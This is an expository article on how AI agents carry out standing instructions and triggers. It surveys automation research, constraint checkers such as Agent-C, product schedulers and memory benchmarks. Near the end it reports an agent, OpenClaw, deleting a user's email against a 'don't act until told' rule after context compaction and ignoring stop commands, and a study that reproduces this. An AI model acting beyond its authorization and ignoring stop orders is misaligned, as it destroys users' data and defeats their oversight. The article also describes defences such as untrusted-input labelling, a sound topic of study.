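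Zhang and colleagues then gave 78 people 7 tasks each from a set of 14. Some participants used an interface modeled on IFTTT, and the others used AutoTap's templates. A larger share of participants got the answer right with the templates on all 14 tasks, though the difference was statistically significant for only five. The templates helped mostly on tasks that need several rules. In one, a robot vacuum gets stuck on a drawstring whenever the curtains are open. Fewer than 5% of the people using the IFTTT-style interface wrote both required rules, whereas more than 55% of those using templates solved the task with one statement. A common mistake was to state that the open curtains and the running vacuum should always occur together, which starts the vacuum each time someone opens the curtains.

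On a task that took two statements or six rules, every participant missed something, whether they used the templates or the rules. Participants also rated the rule interface as somewhat more usable than the templates, at 70.4 against 63.2 on a standard scale, though that difference may be due to chance. The researchers had based the tasks on statements from their first study, which favors the templates. In *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming* (2023), 447 people later wrote statements of this general kind. In some scenarios over 90% wrote a suitable one, and in others nobody did.

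AutoTap produced working rules for 157 of the 158 sets of correct statements from the study. The one set it couldn't handle required the oven door to be both closed and locked when Bobbie is in the kitchen, and AutoTap could attach only one action to each unwanted event. It also repaired 23 of 25 faulty rule sets. Nearly all of the remaining risk is that the user states the wrong thing and AutoTap produces rules for it.

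### Automations that language models write

Most people would rather type a sentence than fill in a template, and language models now turn that sentence into a formal rule. *SMH-Bench* (2026) gave 13 models 1,100 tasks in simulated homes with up to 135 devices. In 150 of the tasks, the model had to write an automation, such as one that turns on the hall and staircase lights at a given brightness when a sensor detects motion. The benchmark checks that the rule would fire at the same times, or in the same device states, as a reference rule. It also checks that the action has the right effect and leaves other devices alone.

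Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on these tasks, at 70.7%, but it carried out 95.3% of simple direct commands under the same conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 68.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 65.3%, compared with about 91% each on direct commands. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 24%. In these runs the prompt included a summary of the whole home. When the models had to look up the devices themselves, GPT-5.4 fell to 49.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 64%, though several open models improved.

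Requiring an exact match with a reference rule may be a little harsh, because a model gets no credit for a different but sensible reading of an ambiguous request. Newer models would also probably score higher. But all 13 models tested did worse at writing a rule for later than at obeying a simple command now.

Web services pose a different difficulty because they offer so many triggers. *FARM* chooses among 1,724 trigger functions and 1,287 action functions. It picked both correctly for 81% of clearly worded requests, 62% of vague ones and 70% of those that involved rarely used functions. These figures measure only the choice of functions, so a rule for "Notify me when it's going to rain tomorrow" could count as correct and still check the weather in the wrong city.

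Models can also repair automations. *SmartHomeSecure* (2026) tested four language models on 100 configuration files with deliberately inserted errors. Three detected the errors in every file and repaired between 87% and 93%. The fourth reported no errors in 12 of the faulty files. Such a tool can only find faults visible in the file, so it would miss a well-formed rule for the wrong city.

### Checking each action against a formula

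A formal rule can also act as a limit on an agent that otherwise works freely. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built Agent-C, which checks each tool call (a command that the model sends to other software) before it runs. Developers write the constraints in a small language. One example is:

```
Before(read(file = f1), True, open(file = f2), f1 == f2)
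```

This means that before the agent reads a file, it must have opened the same file. The `True` could instead be a condition that limits the rule to certain files. The language also has `After`, so the core of the invoice instruction might be:

```
After(read_invoice(id = i), True, forward(id = j), i == j)
```

Agent-C keeps a trace, a list of the tool calls so far with their inputs and outputs. When the model proposes a new call, Agent-C provisionally adds it to the trace and translates the trace and the constraints into first-order logic, which can express "for all" and "there exists". A solver then checks whether any continuation of the trace could still satisfy the constraints. If none could, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another.

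This stops a violation of a `Before` rule in time. With `After`, the missing call could still come, so the solver finds no violation while the run continues. Agent-C therefore adds an end event when the model tries to stop. If the required call is still missing at that point, the run ends with an error, but Agent-C doesn't make the call itself. The method also works only for runs that end. A standing instruction may last for years, so a developer would have to treat each time it is triggered as a separate run.

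Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. On its own, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept to the policy in 93% of the shop tasks and 70% of the airline tasks, and GPT-5 did about the same. With Agent-C, both reached 100%, as the design guarantees. Agent-C also raised the share of shop tasks that Sonnet completed within the policy from 76.5% to 80.5%, and raised it from 11.3% to 42.1% for the small model Qwen3-8B. In 17 further shop tasks, the customer pressed for something forbidden, and Sonnet did harm in 5 of them without Agent-C and in none with it. The checks increased the average time for an ordinary task with Qwen3-32B from 333 seconds to 480.

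The researchers wrote the constraints by hand from a policy document. They then had Sonnet write its own version from the same document, and Qwen3-8B got identical scores on the shop tasks with either version. This is encouraging for translation by language models, although a company's policy document is more carefully written than an instruction a user types in a hurry.

### Showing, telling or enforcing

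*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) compares blocking with gentler ways of giving an agent the same information. In the test, a user gives the agent a purchasing plan and then asks for its steps out of order over 44 turns. The user also cancels a step, changes what some steps depend on and mentions finished steps again. The agent has to carry out each eligible step exactly once, unless the user orders a redo. An agent faces the same problem when a client resends an invoice that the agent has already forwarded.

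The researchers kept the model, the task rules and the conversations fixed, and varied how strongly the record of the steps acted on the agent:

- Transcript: the agent has only the plan and the conversation so far.
- Checklist: an exact, up-to-date list of the steps appears at every turn.
- Directives: a separate module works out which step the user means and tells the agent what to do, for example that the step is already done.
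- Enforcement: the agent gets the same directives, and a gate refuses any action that the record rules out.

The table shows the share of conversations without a single error, for plans of ten steps.

| | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B, reasoning at each turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 25% | 38% | 80% |
| Checklist | 32% | 55% | 80% |
| Directives | 68% | 84% | 88% |
| Enforcement | 98% | 98% | 95% |

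The checklist helped surprisingly little. In one conversation, the larger model wrote that the step was already marked as done, then repeated it. It scored 70% when it kept its own unverified list and 55% with the accurate checklist, perhaps because writing something down influences a model's behavior more than reading it does.

Success with the three weaker methods depends on what the model does with the information, so it improves with the model. The smaller model obeyed 85% of the directives that told it to hold back, the larger one 95%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest model in the study, all of them. Enforcement doesn't depend on obedience. An agent with no memory at all, which simply tries to carry out every request, succeeded in 99% of conversations behind the gate. So the flat line measures how accurate the gate's record is, and a better model has almost nothing left to add. (Part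 of its lead comes from strict scoring, which treats a reply as carrying out the step if it cites the step's code and the new request's work-order number, even in a refusal. Under more lenient scoring, enforcement no longer beat directives significantly for the larger model.)

The gate can refuse an action but can't make the agent take one, so most of the remaining errors were required steps that the agent didn't take. The gate also depends on a model call that matches each message to a step. When another model reworded the user's messages, the matching was still right about 98% of the time, but that means roughly one mistake per 44-turn conversation. Success with enforcement fell from 100% to 78%, and with directives from 92% to 58%. The transcript and checklist results didn't change significantly, since neither uses the matching.

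The ranking reversed on PM-Bench, which tests whether an agent can recognize from free text that a deferred task is due. The larger model scored 77% when it could see the record and 70% to 72% with the gates. The smaller model scored 63% with the transcript alone and 55% with a gate that enforced the matching call's judgment. That gate blocked about 22 choices per run, of which 17 were correct.

This suggests that, in the hybrid arrangement, code should enforce the rule against forwarding an invoice twice but not the judgment of whether an email is an invoice. A program can record whether the agent has already forwarded a particular invoice, so a gate can safely block a second copy. Deciding whether an email is an invoice requires interpreting free text, and a gate that enforced that decision would also hold back some of the bills that Dana has to pay.

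## How current agent products schedule and trigger work

Commercial agents divide the work much as the hybrid arrangement does. According to OpenAI, the trigger in ChatGPT determines when a task runs, and the saved prompt determines what each run does. Ordinary software handles the trigger. Before a model reads the prompt, this software has determined which occurrences count, how many of them go into one run, and whether a missed run will still happen.

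These decisions are part of what the instruction means in practice, but the user doesn't make them and may not know about them. They differ between products and change often. In June 2026, IT Brief New Zealand reported that ChatGPT's monitoring tasks were designed to check periodically rather than react to events. On 25 August, Engadget reported that ChatGPT had event triggers as well.

### From an occurrence to a run

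A program can learn about an event by polling (checking at intervals) or by receiving a webhook, a message that another service sends as soon as the event happens. ChatGPT's monitoring tasks poll. One of OpenAI's examples is the request "Let me know when my package is delivered", which ChatGPT turns into an hourly check of the user's Gmail. The user asked about the delivery, but the task reacts to an email about it. The notification can therefore come up to an hour after the email, or never if the courier doesn't send one.

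ChatGPT's event-triggered tasks use webhooks from Gmail, Slack and GitHub, and each service reports only certain events. On Slack, a task can respond to new messages in channels the user selects, and the user can choose whether thread replies count. As of 2 September 2026, OpenAI did not support reactions, edits, deletions or direct messages as triggers. If a client sends an invoice in a direct message and later edits it to correct the amount, neither action starts a run.

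On Gmail, a subject filter for "invoice" would miss the "October statement", just as the Sieve script did. Without a filter, every new email can start a run. As of late November 2026, OpenAI allows 30 such runs an hour and 720 a day across all of a user's event-triggered tasks. An office that gets 200 emails in an eight-hour day averages 25 an hour, so a busy hour could exceed the hourly cap even if the invoice task were the only one.

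ChatGPT may also merge events that arrive close together into a single run, so the prompt has to work for several events as well as one. "Forward it to Dana" is unclear when three emails start the run, but "Forward each invoice in the new messages to Dana" works for any number. Pending events appear on the Scheduled page, where the user can start them manually.

Claude Code, by contrast, starts a new session for each matching GitHub event, so two updates to the same pull request (a proposed change to some code) produce two sessions that share no memory. Each session clearly concerns one update, but the later session may repeat a comment that the earlier one already left. Claude Code also has hourly caps for each task and each account. According to Anthropic, as of 12 November 2026, it drops events above the cap until the hour is over. If a script opens more pull requests in a few minutes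 than the cap allows, the extra ones never get a review, and the author of a pull request can't tell whether its event was dropped or is just slow.

Google's personal agent, Gemini Spark, offers two kinds of monitor in addition to time-based schedules. A Gmail monitor starts a task when an email satisfies a Gmail filter. Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark* gives the example of emails from the user's manager that contain an action item. A filter can test the sender, but presumably the model has to judge whether there is an action item. Topic monitors watch subjects such as news, sports and local events, and Google warns against using them for anything urgent, such as buying tickets the moment they go on sale. As of 29 July 2026, a schedule also doesn't run if the user has reached a usage limit or already has 15 tasks running, so Spark may not act every time a "whenever"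 condition is met.

Some products also restrict which facts can serve as events and which as states. In Google Home, as of 24 August 2026, a temperature sensor can start an automation but can't be a condition, according to Google's *Supported automation starters, conditions & actions*. So a user can't enter "When I get home, if it's above 80 degrees, turn on the fan." They can have the temperature rising above 80 start the automation and make someone being home the condition, but then the fan won't turn on for a person who comes home to a house that is already above 80.

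Claude Code's filters for pull requests can cause the same problem. A user who wants reviews of finished work might have the task run when a pull request is opened and exclude drafts. A pull request that opens as a draft fails the filter, and finishing it later doesn't count as opening it, so Claude never reviews it unless the task also responds to later changes. Two similar-looking text filters also behave differently. "Contains hotfix" matches any title that includes the word, while "matches regex hotfix" matches only a title that is exactly "hotfix".

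Google Home treats "when" as "whenever" by default, so "Turn on the lights when I get home" creates a repeating automation. That default is reasonable, at least for lights, but a user who wants the automation to run once has to include words like "only once" or "the next time". The automation then deletes itself once it starts.

### What the saved prompt authorizes

Products differ in how much of the interpretation the user sees before a rule takes effect. With Google Home, the user checks the rule before saving it. Alexa+, the version of Amazon's assistant built on language models, saves the rule first. If the user asks aloud for music and bedroom lights every weekday at 7 am, Alexa creates and saves the routine, then reports that it succeeded or lists the errors, according to Amazon's *About Routines by Voice with Alexa+*. A success report means that the routine exists, but the user still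 has to look at it to find out whether the lights will also come on in the rest of the house.

The user also chooses whether a routine applies to the whole home or to one person's profile, and can set it to start only when Alexa recognizes a particular person's voice or face, according to Amazon's *Create an Alexa Routine in the Alexa App*. These settings determine whom "I" refers to in an instruction such as "when I say good night, lock the doors".

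When a Claude cloud task starts running, Claude may receive text from several sources, and Claude Code treats text from each differently. It treats the saved prompt as an assignment but not as an approval. Anthropic's reason is that a trigger shows only that an authorized session on the user's account saved the prompt earlier, not that the user is present or would agree to what the agent is now considering.

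An API trigger lets another program start a task over the internet and send text with it, such as the body of an error alert. Anyone who obtains the task's access token can send this text, so Claude Code puts it in a block labeled as untrusted data and tells Claude not to follow instructions in it unless the saved prompt says to. If the saved prompt doesn't mention the block, Claude treats the alert as background and may do nothing about it. Anthropic therefore advises users to write a prompt that explicitly asks Claude to investigate the alert in the block.

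Anything the user types when starting a task with the Run now button gets the same label. If someone starts the invoice task by hand and adds "leave out Acme today", Claude should not act on the remark unless the saved prompt allows for such remarks. Trusting the text by default would let anyone with a leaked token give the agent orders. The restriction seems overcautious when a person has just clicked a button and is clearly present, but one sentence in the saved prompt is enough to lift it.

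When no user is present, a classifier model usually allows or blocks the actions that would otherwise need approval. A run continues after one block, but after repeated blocks a permission prompt appears in the session and the run waits until somebody answers. This is a recent change, or at least a clarification. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* still listed cloud tasks as running without permission prompts.

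The type of trigger can also affect what a run may do. In Claude Code's "Accept edits" mode, which doesn't use the classifier, a run that starts on schedule can usually publish a new web page, visible only to the user, without asking. A run that starts from an API call or a GitHub event has to ask first. The user wrote the prompt in advance in both cases, but outsiders can cause a GitHub event and can't trigger a scheduled run.

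Some companies suggest that users state limits in the prompt itself. One example in Microsoft's *Updates to Scheduled Prompts in Copilot Chat*, as of 3 December 2026, asks Copilot every other Wednesday to review the next ten business days and propose solutions to conflicts, and it ends with "Do not change my calendar." The sample prompt in OpenAI's *Set up scheduled tasks* asks for meeting briefs "without sending messages or changing events". Stating limits lets users rule out a few things they never want, since they can't list in advance everything they would approve.

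Removing access is safer than relying on such a sentence, because an agent that isn't connected to the calendar can't change it. This step is easy to overlook in Claude Code, where a new cloud task includes all of the user's connected services by default and the user has to remove the ones it doesn't need. Google warns in *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* that if a schedule runs while the user is offline, they may not be able to stop an unintended action.

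An organization can also withdraw permission for a whole feature. When the owner of a Claude team account turns off scheduled tasks, existing tasks stop running. Microsoft says that after an administrator disables the setting behind scheduled prompts in Copilot, existing prompts keep running until their schedule finishes, but the users who wrote them can no longer manage them. An administrator who disabled the setting because of a bad prompt would therefore leave that prompt running and prevent its author from fixing it.

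### What "at nine" means

Even a trigger that depends only on the clock leaves room for interpretation. The table shows when a daily task set for 9:00 actually starts.

| Product | Start of a task set for 9:00 | Source and date (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, free plan | In a broad window such as "morning" | OpenAI, late November |
| ChatGPT, paid plans | At 9:00 | OpenAI, late November |
| Claude cloud tasks | Sometimes several minutes late | Anthropic, 12 November |
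| Claude Desktop | A few minutes late, if the computer is awake | Anthropic, 16 November |
| Claude Code's /loop command | Up to 30 minutes late | Anthropic, 22 October |
| Gemini Spark | At about 9:00 | Google, 29 July |

Anthropic shifts the start times of scheduled tasks so that thousands of them don't all start on the hour. With /loop, which repeats a prompt while a session is open, a recurring task may start half an hour late, but a one-time task set for the hour runs at most 90 seconds early. This difference looks like a good guess about what users mean, since a person who asks for a reminder at 3 pm probably has something to do then, whereas a daily report can wait.

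Time zones cause larger errors. Claude Code stores schedules as cron expressions, which have five fields for the minute, hour, day of the month, month and day of the week. For example, `0 9 * * *` means 9:00 every day. Claude Desktop and /loop use local time, but cloud tasks use UTC unless another zone is specified. A cloud task with this schedule would therefore run at 1 or 2 am in Los Angeles, depending on daylight saving time.

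Gemini Spark keeps a schedule in the time zone where the user created it. If someone in New York sets up a 7 am briefing and then flies to London, the briefing arrives at noon London time. A briefing should follow the user's time zone, but a message that the New York office expects at the start of its day should stay on New York time. Location-based tasks can also stay tied to where the user set them up. When Google introduced scheduled actions, a separate feature of the Gemini app, in 2025, 9to5Google reported that location-related actions would keep using the place where the user created them. A traveler who asks at home for "the weather here" every morning would keep getting the weather at home.

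Counterintuitively, when a cron expression restricts both the day of the month and the day of the week, a date matches if it fits either one. Suppose a user asks for a report at 9 am on the first of the month if it is a Monday, and a model translates this as `0 9 1 * 1`. The user expects one or two reports a year, but the task will run every Monday and on the first of every month, about five times a month.

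### Three missed mornings

Suppose a user gives Claude Desktop the instruction "Each morning at 9, summarize yesterday's invoices" and then keeps the laptop closed from Monday evening until 8 pm on Thursday. The task misses its runs on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, which would have covered the invoices from Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. The next regular run, on Friday, covers Thursday's invoices. Whether the invoices from the other three days get summarized depends on the scheduler's policy for missed runs and on which date the model takes "yesterday" to be.

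| What the scheduler does | Runs on Thursday evening | Days summarized |
|---|---|---|
| Skips missed runs | 0 | None |
| Runs once | 1 | Wednesday |
| Runs for every missed day, using the current date | 3 | Wednesday, three times |
| Runs for every missed day, using each run's original date | 3 | Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday |

As of 16 November 2026, when the app starts or the computer wakes, Claude Desktop checks each scheduled task for runs missed in the last seven days. If a task has missed any, Claude Desktop starts one catch-up run for the most recent and discards the rest. Anthropic gives the example of a daily task that misses six days and runs once. It also warns that a task scheduled for 9 am might run at 11 pm.

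The result gets worse if the user opens the laptop at half past midnight instead of 8 pm. The catch-up run still replaces Thursday morning's run, but it is now Friday, so "yesterday" means Thursday. No run summarizes Wednesday's invoices, and the regular 9 am run summarizes Thursday's a second time. To avoid this, the scheduler would have to give the model the date of the missed run. Without that date, running once for every missed day is useless, because all three runs would use the current date.

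The seven-day limit matters most for tasks that run rarely. If a monthly report is due on the 1st and the laptop stays shut until the 10th, the missed run falls outside the limit, and the user gets no report until the next month.

Other products mostly handle missed runs by running once or skipping them. Cortex Code, a coding agent from the data company Snowflake, makes up only the latest missed run, according to Snowflake's *Scheduled tasks*. With /loop, if several runs come due while Claude is busy, the prompt runs once when Claude is free. Claude's cloud tasks skip runs while a needed GitHub connection is missing or expired. If that lasts 72 hours, the task turns off until the user turns it back on. A user with a daily task loses at most about three runs by reconnecting within that time. If they reconnect later and don't notice that the task is off, they keep losing runs.

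None of these companies describes an option to run a timed task once for each time it was missed. ChatGPT's list of pending events comes closest because it keeps events until a run handles them, but it doesn't store missed run times, and a single run may handle several events.

Skipping missed runs suits instructions that are useful only at the scheduled time. On Thursday evening, users are unlikely to want an agent to carry out three days of missed "turn on the bedroom light at 7" runs or deliver Tuesday's weather forecast. Skipping also suits frequent checks, because the next check will find whatever the missed one would have found.

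After several missed runs, running the task once is right when that run does the work of all the missed ones. If the instruction is to sort the inbox every night, a single run on Thursday sorts everything that has piled up since Monday, and two more would change nothing. A practical test is whether running the task twice in a row achieves more than running it once, which it doesn't for sorting an inbox or backing up a folder.

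The invoice summary fails that test under its original wording, because each run covers a different day. Daily summaries, daily sales log entries and daily checks that the cash register balances all need a run for every missed day. But several late runs at once can do harm if each one contacts somebody. Three internal summaries within a minute are a small nuisance, but a customer who receives three "daily" updates at once will wonder what went wrong.

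If a task comes due while its previous run is still going, Claude Desktop skips the new run and records the reason in the task's history. This prevents two runs from editing the same document at once. Skipping suits a job that can start later, but it loses work if each run has its own material to process.

The user can often get around the scheduler's policy by changing the prompt. For a daily code review, Anthropic suggests telling Claude to look only at today's commits (saved changes to the code) and, if the run starts after 5 pm, to skip the review and post a summary of what it missed. For the invoices, a better wording is "summarize all invoices that have arrived since the last summary". A single catch-up run then covers everything from Monday to Thursday evening, and Friday's run picks up from there. Several of Anthropic's examples work this way, such as a task that labels the issues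 opened since the last run.

To follow that wording, the agent needs the date of the last summary. ChatGPT's monitoring tasks can use information from earlier runs, but a Claude cloud task normally starts a new session each time. The run history is not a reliable substitute, because Claude Code counts a run as succeeded if its session ended without a reported failure. A run that couldn't reach the inbox because of a blocked network request or a missing tool can still count, and the problem appears only in the transcript. If that happens on Tuesday and the prompt says "since the last run", Wednesday's run starts from Tuesday morning and omits everything Tuesday's run failed to read. The prompt should therefore have the agent find the last summary it delivered, in the user's email or a Slack channel, and continue from the date on it.

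## Whether a model notices that the trigger has occurred

A scheduler starts a run when a set time arrives or another service reports an event, but many standing instructions have no scheduler behind them. A user who has an agent clearing a backlog of email might add, "and whenever you come across an invoice from a client, forward it to Dana". No software checks for invoices. The instruction is one sentence in the agent's context (the text available to the model while it works), and the model has to recall it when an invoice appears, while doing another job.

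### Remembering and noticing

Psychologists use the term prospective memory for people's ability to remember to do something at the right moment without being asked. In 1990, Gilles Einstein and Mark McDaniel distinguished event-based tasks, such as passing on a message when you next see a colleague, from time-based ones, such as taking a pill at nine. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) cites an estimate from the 1980s that failures of prospective memory may make up about half of everyday forgetting.

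Someone who fails to pass on a message to a colleague may have forgotten it, or may be able to repeat it if asked but not think of it when they see the colleague. The remedy for an agent depends on which kind of failure has occurred. If the instruction is no longer in the context, something has to put it back. If the instruction is still there but the model doesn't connect it with the email it has just opened, storing it more safely won't help.

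The problem of noticing mostly did not arise in the 2023 work on standing instructions in user profiles, because the user had just asked for something, such as a restaurant booking, and consulting the profile was already part of the model's task. Even so, the best method produced exactly the right program calls less than half the time on the work's dataset, NLSI, which has more than 2,400 conversations.

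### A cello in the trunk

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TriggerBench*, tested noticing separately from remembering. In one of their examples, the user mentions early in a conversation that a cello is in the trunk of the taxi. Several exchanges about other things follow. Then the user writes "I've arrived", and a good assistant brings up the cello. (The cellist Yo-Yo Ma once left his in a taxi this way.)

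The benchmark has 488 scenarios of five kinds: objects or settings left in a risky state, deadlines, rules the user has laid down, interrupted tasks, and temporary shortcuts in code. Each scenario comes in two or three versions, which makes 1,265 tasks:

- Clean: the trigger arrives by itself.
- Overloaded: the user adds an unrelated request to the same message.
- Negative: something in between has removed the need, for example because the user has already taken the cello out, so the model should not mention it. Only 289 tasks are of this type.

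To make sure each scenario was fair, the researchers checked that a strong model could solve it when shown only the early remark and the trigger. They also checked that the trigger alone didn't prompt the reminder. The table shows the share of tasks that some of OpenAI's models got right, as graded by GPT-4o.

| Model | Clean | Overloaded | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.9% | 22.3% | 82.7% |
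| GPT-4.1 | 73.4% | 36.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 89.8% | 64.5% | 42.9% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 98.2% | 91.6% | 43.9% |

GPT-4o usually missed the trigger if the user asked for anything else in the same message. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning hardly ever missed a clean trigger, but it also gave reminders in 56% of the cases that didn't need one. Given ten clean triggers and ten cases where the need had passed, GPT-5.2 would catch all ten triggers and give five or six pointless reminders, while GPT-4o would catch six and give about two. A pointless reminder only takes the user a glance to read, so GPT-5.2 is clearly the better assistant here. The choice would be much less obvious if the action were to forward a document or delete a file.

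Zhang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which models that speak up more are worse at keeping quiet. That roughly fits the comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, but not the two GPT-5.2 rows. High reasoning raised the overloaded score by 27 points and barely changed the negative score, so the false alarms don't seem to result from noticing more.

Even GPT-5.2, the newest model tested, is now several releases old, so GPT-4o's misses are mostly of historical interest. The false alarms are more worrying because the stronger model did worse on them.

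### Saying it outright

Nobody in these scenarios asks for a reminder, whereas a standing instruction is an explicit request. For a closer comparison, the researchers added a request to the early remark, along the lines of "give me a heads-up if I forget", without revealing what the trigger would be. They then ran GPT-4.1 on both wordings. These are its scores on the scenarios about objects and settings, in the ordinary conversations and in versions that unrelated dialogue stretched to 40,000 tokens. (Tokens are the word fragments that models read, and 40,000 of them make about 30,000 English words.)

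| Version | Remark only | With a request | Remark only, 40,000 tokens | With a request, 40,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 57.4% | 100.0% | 31.5% | 80.6% |
| Overloaded | 25.0% | 60.2% | 13.0% | 40.7% |
| Negative | 82.4% | 73.2% | 83.3% | 73.2% |

Asking outright helped a great deal, but it also raised the false alarm rate from about 18% to 27%, and it didn't solve the problem of overloaded triggers. Even in a short conversation, GPT-4.1 missed 40% of the reminders the user had asked for when the triggering message contained another request. Real emails are often like that. A client who sends an invoice may also ask to move Thursday's meeting, and an agent that reschedules the meeting can fail to forward the invoice.

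A real standing instruction also names its trigger, which could make the trigger easier to notice. In the scenarios where the user has laid down a rule, the trigger nearly always repeats a word from the rule, and GPT-4.1 caught 96.2% of the clean ones even without a request. In the scenarios about objects, deadlines and interrupted tasks, over 94% of the triggers share no content word with the earlier remark. "Whenever a client emails an invoice" should therefore work well on an email titled "Invoice 0417" and less well on one titled "October statement". Current models can surely recognize that a statement may be a bill, but an agent busy sorting mail might not check whether this one is.

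### Distance and hard work

To separate forgetting from failing to notice, Zhang and colleagues wrote 440 direct questions to go with the scenarios, such as "Where is the cello located?" With the same conversation in its context, GPT-4o answered at least 98% of these correctly, even when the conversation was 100,000 tokens long. But it gave unprompted reminders over 90% of the time when it saw only the remark and the trigger, and under 40% of the time at 100,000 tokens. So at that length the model could still find the information when asked, but mostly didn't use it without prompting.

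This means a user can't check an agent by asking "Do you remember what to do with invoices?" The agent will answer correctly, but a correct answer is only weak evidence that it will act when an invoice arrives.

Reasoning models decline less over long distances. At 40,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning fell from 98.2% to 92.6% on clean triggers and from 91.6% to 78.3% on overloaded ones.

The kind of intervening work matters, as well as its length. In another experiment, the reasoning model Qwen3-235B worked on a problem from AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, between the remark and the trigger. It gave the reminder about 76% of the time after problems that took about 3,000 tokens of reasoning, and about 40% of the time after the hardest ones, which took around 50,000. Among attempts of 30,000 to 50,000 tokens, the rate was 47% if the model had solved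 the problem and 38% if it had not. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that failed attempts leave the model with less spare capacity, but the failed attempts may also have been longer within that range.

Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, found a similar effect within a single answer. Each of the 90 test prompts contained a writing task and a formatting rule, such as ending with an exact phrase. Three models (o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B) followed 86% to 89% of the rules when the prompt contained nothing else, and 67% to 72% when it also included five arithmetic problems.

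Compliance fell most for rules about the end of the answer. With one arithmetic problem added, DeepSeek's success at closing with the required phrase dropped by 50 percentage points, while compliance with bans on particular words barely fell. There were only six prompts for each type of rule, so the individual figures are rough. Mittal's explanation is that a ban applies to every word the model writes, while a closing phrase applies only once, after hundreds of words about something else. An instruction about invoices is more like the closing phrase, because it is irrelevant for most of the job and then applies briefly.

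Mittal then put the rule under a heading in capitals and ended the prompt with a line asking the model to follow all formatting instructions. Compliance rose to between 90% and 100%. This comparison overstates the reminder's effect, because these prompts also left out the original writing task, so the models had less to do. In a separate arithmetic test, adding a formatting rule lowered o4-mini's accuracy on a single problem from 93% to 86%. Mittal reports a larger drop, from 93% to 27%, but that compares one problem without a rule to three problems with one.

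Reminders are easy to add, and software can add them without knowing whether the trigger has occurred. For example, it could put the line "If this is an invoice from a client, forward it to Dana" beneath every email a mail agent opens, so that the instruction is always close to the email the agent is reading. This works as long as there are only a few such instructions and the trigger appears in something the agent opens anyway.

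### Triggers that the agent has to look for

An agent can't see some triggers unless it checks for them. If it has promised to book an appointment when a slot opens, it will see the slot only if it visits the booking page. PM-Bench tests this in a simulated week of 80 steps, adapted from a board game that psychologists use to study prospective memory. At each step, the agent reads a short scene ("You make breakfast"), picks an ordinary activity, and selects the deferred tasks that are due now from a menu that includes decoys. Some triggers appear in the scene, and others appear in 11 hidden channels that the agent has to query, including a clock and an inbox.

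The score, called F1, counts missed tasks and false alarms together. If h is the number of due tasks the agent carried out, m the number it missed and f the number of actions it took that weren't due, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2h}{2h + m + f}$$

An agent that carries out 8 of 10 due tasks and takes 4 actions that weren't due scores 16/22, or 73%. That is about what GPT-5.4 got with no special support (72.5%). GPT-5.3-Codex got 78.9%. GPT-5.4 reached 79.1% when it could switch on a "heartbeat", a periodic nudge to consider checking the channels. (The paper's abstract gives 65.1% as the best result and credits it to GPT-5.4, but the detailed results show that this is the average of all eight models with the optional heartbeat.)

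The agents did worst on hidden triggers. With the optional heartbeat, they carried out on average only 10% of the tasks whose triggers were in a channel other than the clock. One reason is that they rarely looked for triggers. Without any support, the eight models made a total of 106 queries in 640 steps. But looking more often wasn't enough, since a setup in which several copies of a model proposed queries made 1,661 and still caught only 5% of these tasks. A compulsory nudge every 30 simulated minutes raised the share to 15.8%, but it also raised false alarms over the eight runs from 199 to 489, and the average score was slightly lower than with no nudges.

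These results support using the hybrid arrangement wherever ordinary software can detect the trigger. A webhook fires regardless of what else the model is working on, and a program that checks a booking page every ten minutes uses very little compute.

### When the instruction disappears

On long jobs, the model may lose the instruction entirely. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When an agent nears that limit, most agent software performs compaction, which replaces the earlier text with a model-written summary of the work so far. If the summary leaves out the instruction, the agent can recover it only by finding it in a file.

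The best-known case, from February 2026, involved Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta and was using OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, on a Mac mini at home. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue describes asking the agent to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had handled a small test inbox well for weeks. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent, in Yue's account, "lost my original instruction". It began deleting mail, and one of its commands was meant to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of emails to keep. Yue told it to stop three times from a phone, but it didn't stop, and Yue had to run to the computer. Fortune (2026) reported that Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake". It also reported that the agent deleted the entire inbox,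 which is more than the screenshots Willison describes show.

Yue attributes this to compaction. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the agent ignored the orders to stop. Those orders came after the summary, so the summary couldn't have lost them. Perhaps the agent didn't read them until it had finished what it was doing.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with the open model gpt-oss-120b in *Lost in Context Compaction*. The agent was told to review an inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until the user said so. After compaction, it got a message such as "continue", which didn't authorize any deletions. It deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but deleted some afterward in 30 of them.

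The summary kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the rule was lost (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 where it survived (8%). When the researchers restated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of the 100 sessions. So losing the rule was the main cause of the deletions, but not the only one. Some summaries also changed the task. One turned a request for suggestions into a plan to delete promotional mail and spam, and an agent can easily override a rule that contradicts the stated plan.

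In a larger test, the same team inserted rules of this kind into conversations of about 100,000 tokens and had models, most of them small, compact the conversations. On average, 17% of the rules survived. GPT-5.4-mini, which compacted conversations of 220,000 tokens, kept from 7% to 98% of the rules, depending on the type of conversation. Adding "This is an important constraint" or repeating the rule helped somewhat, but neither guaranteed that the rule would survive.

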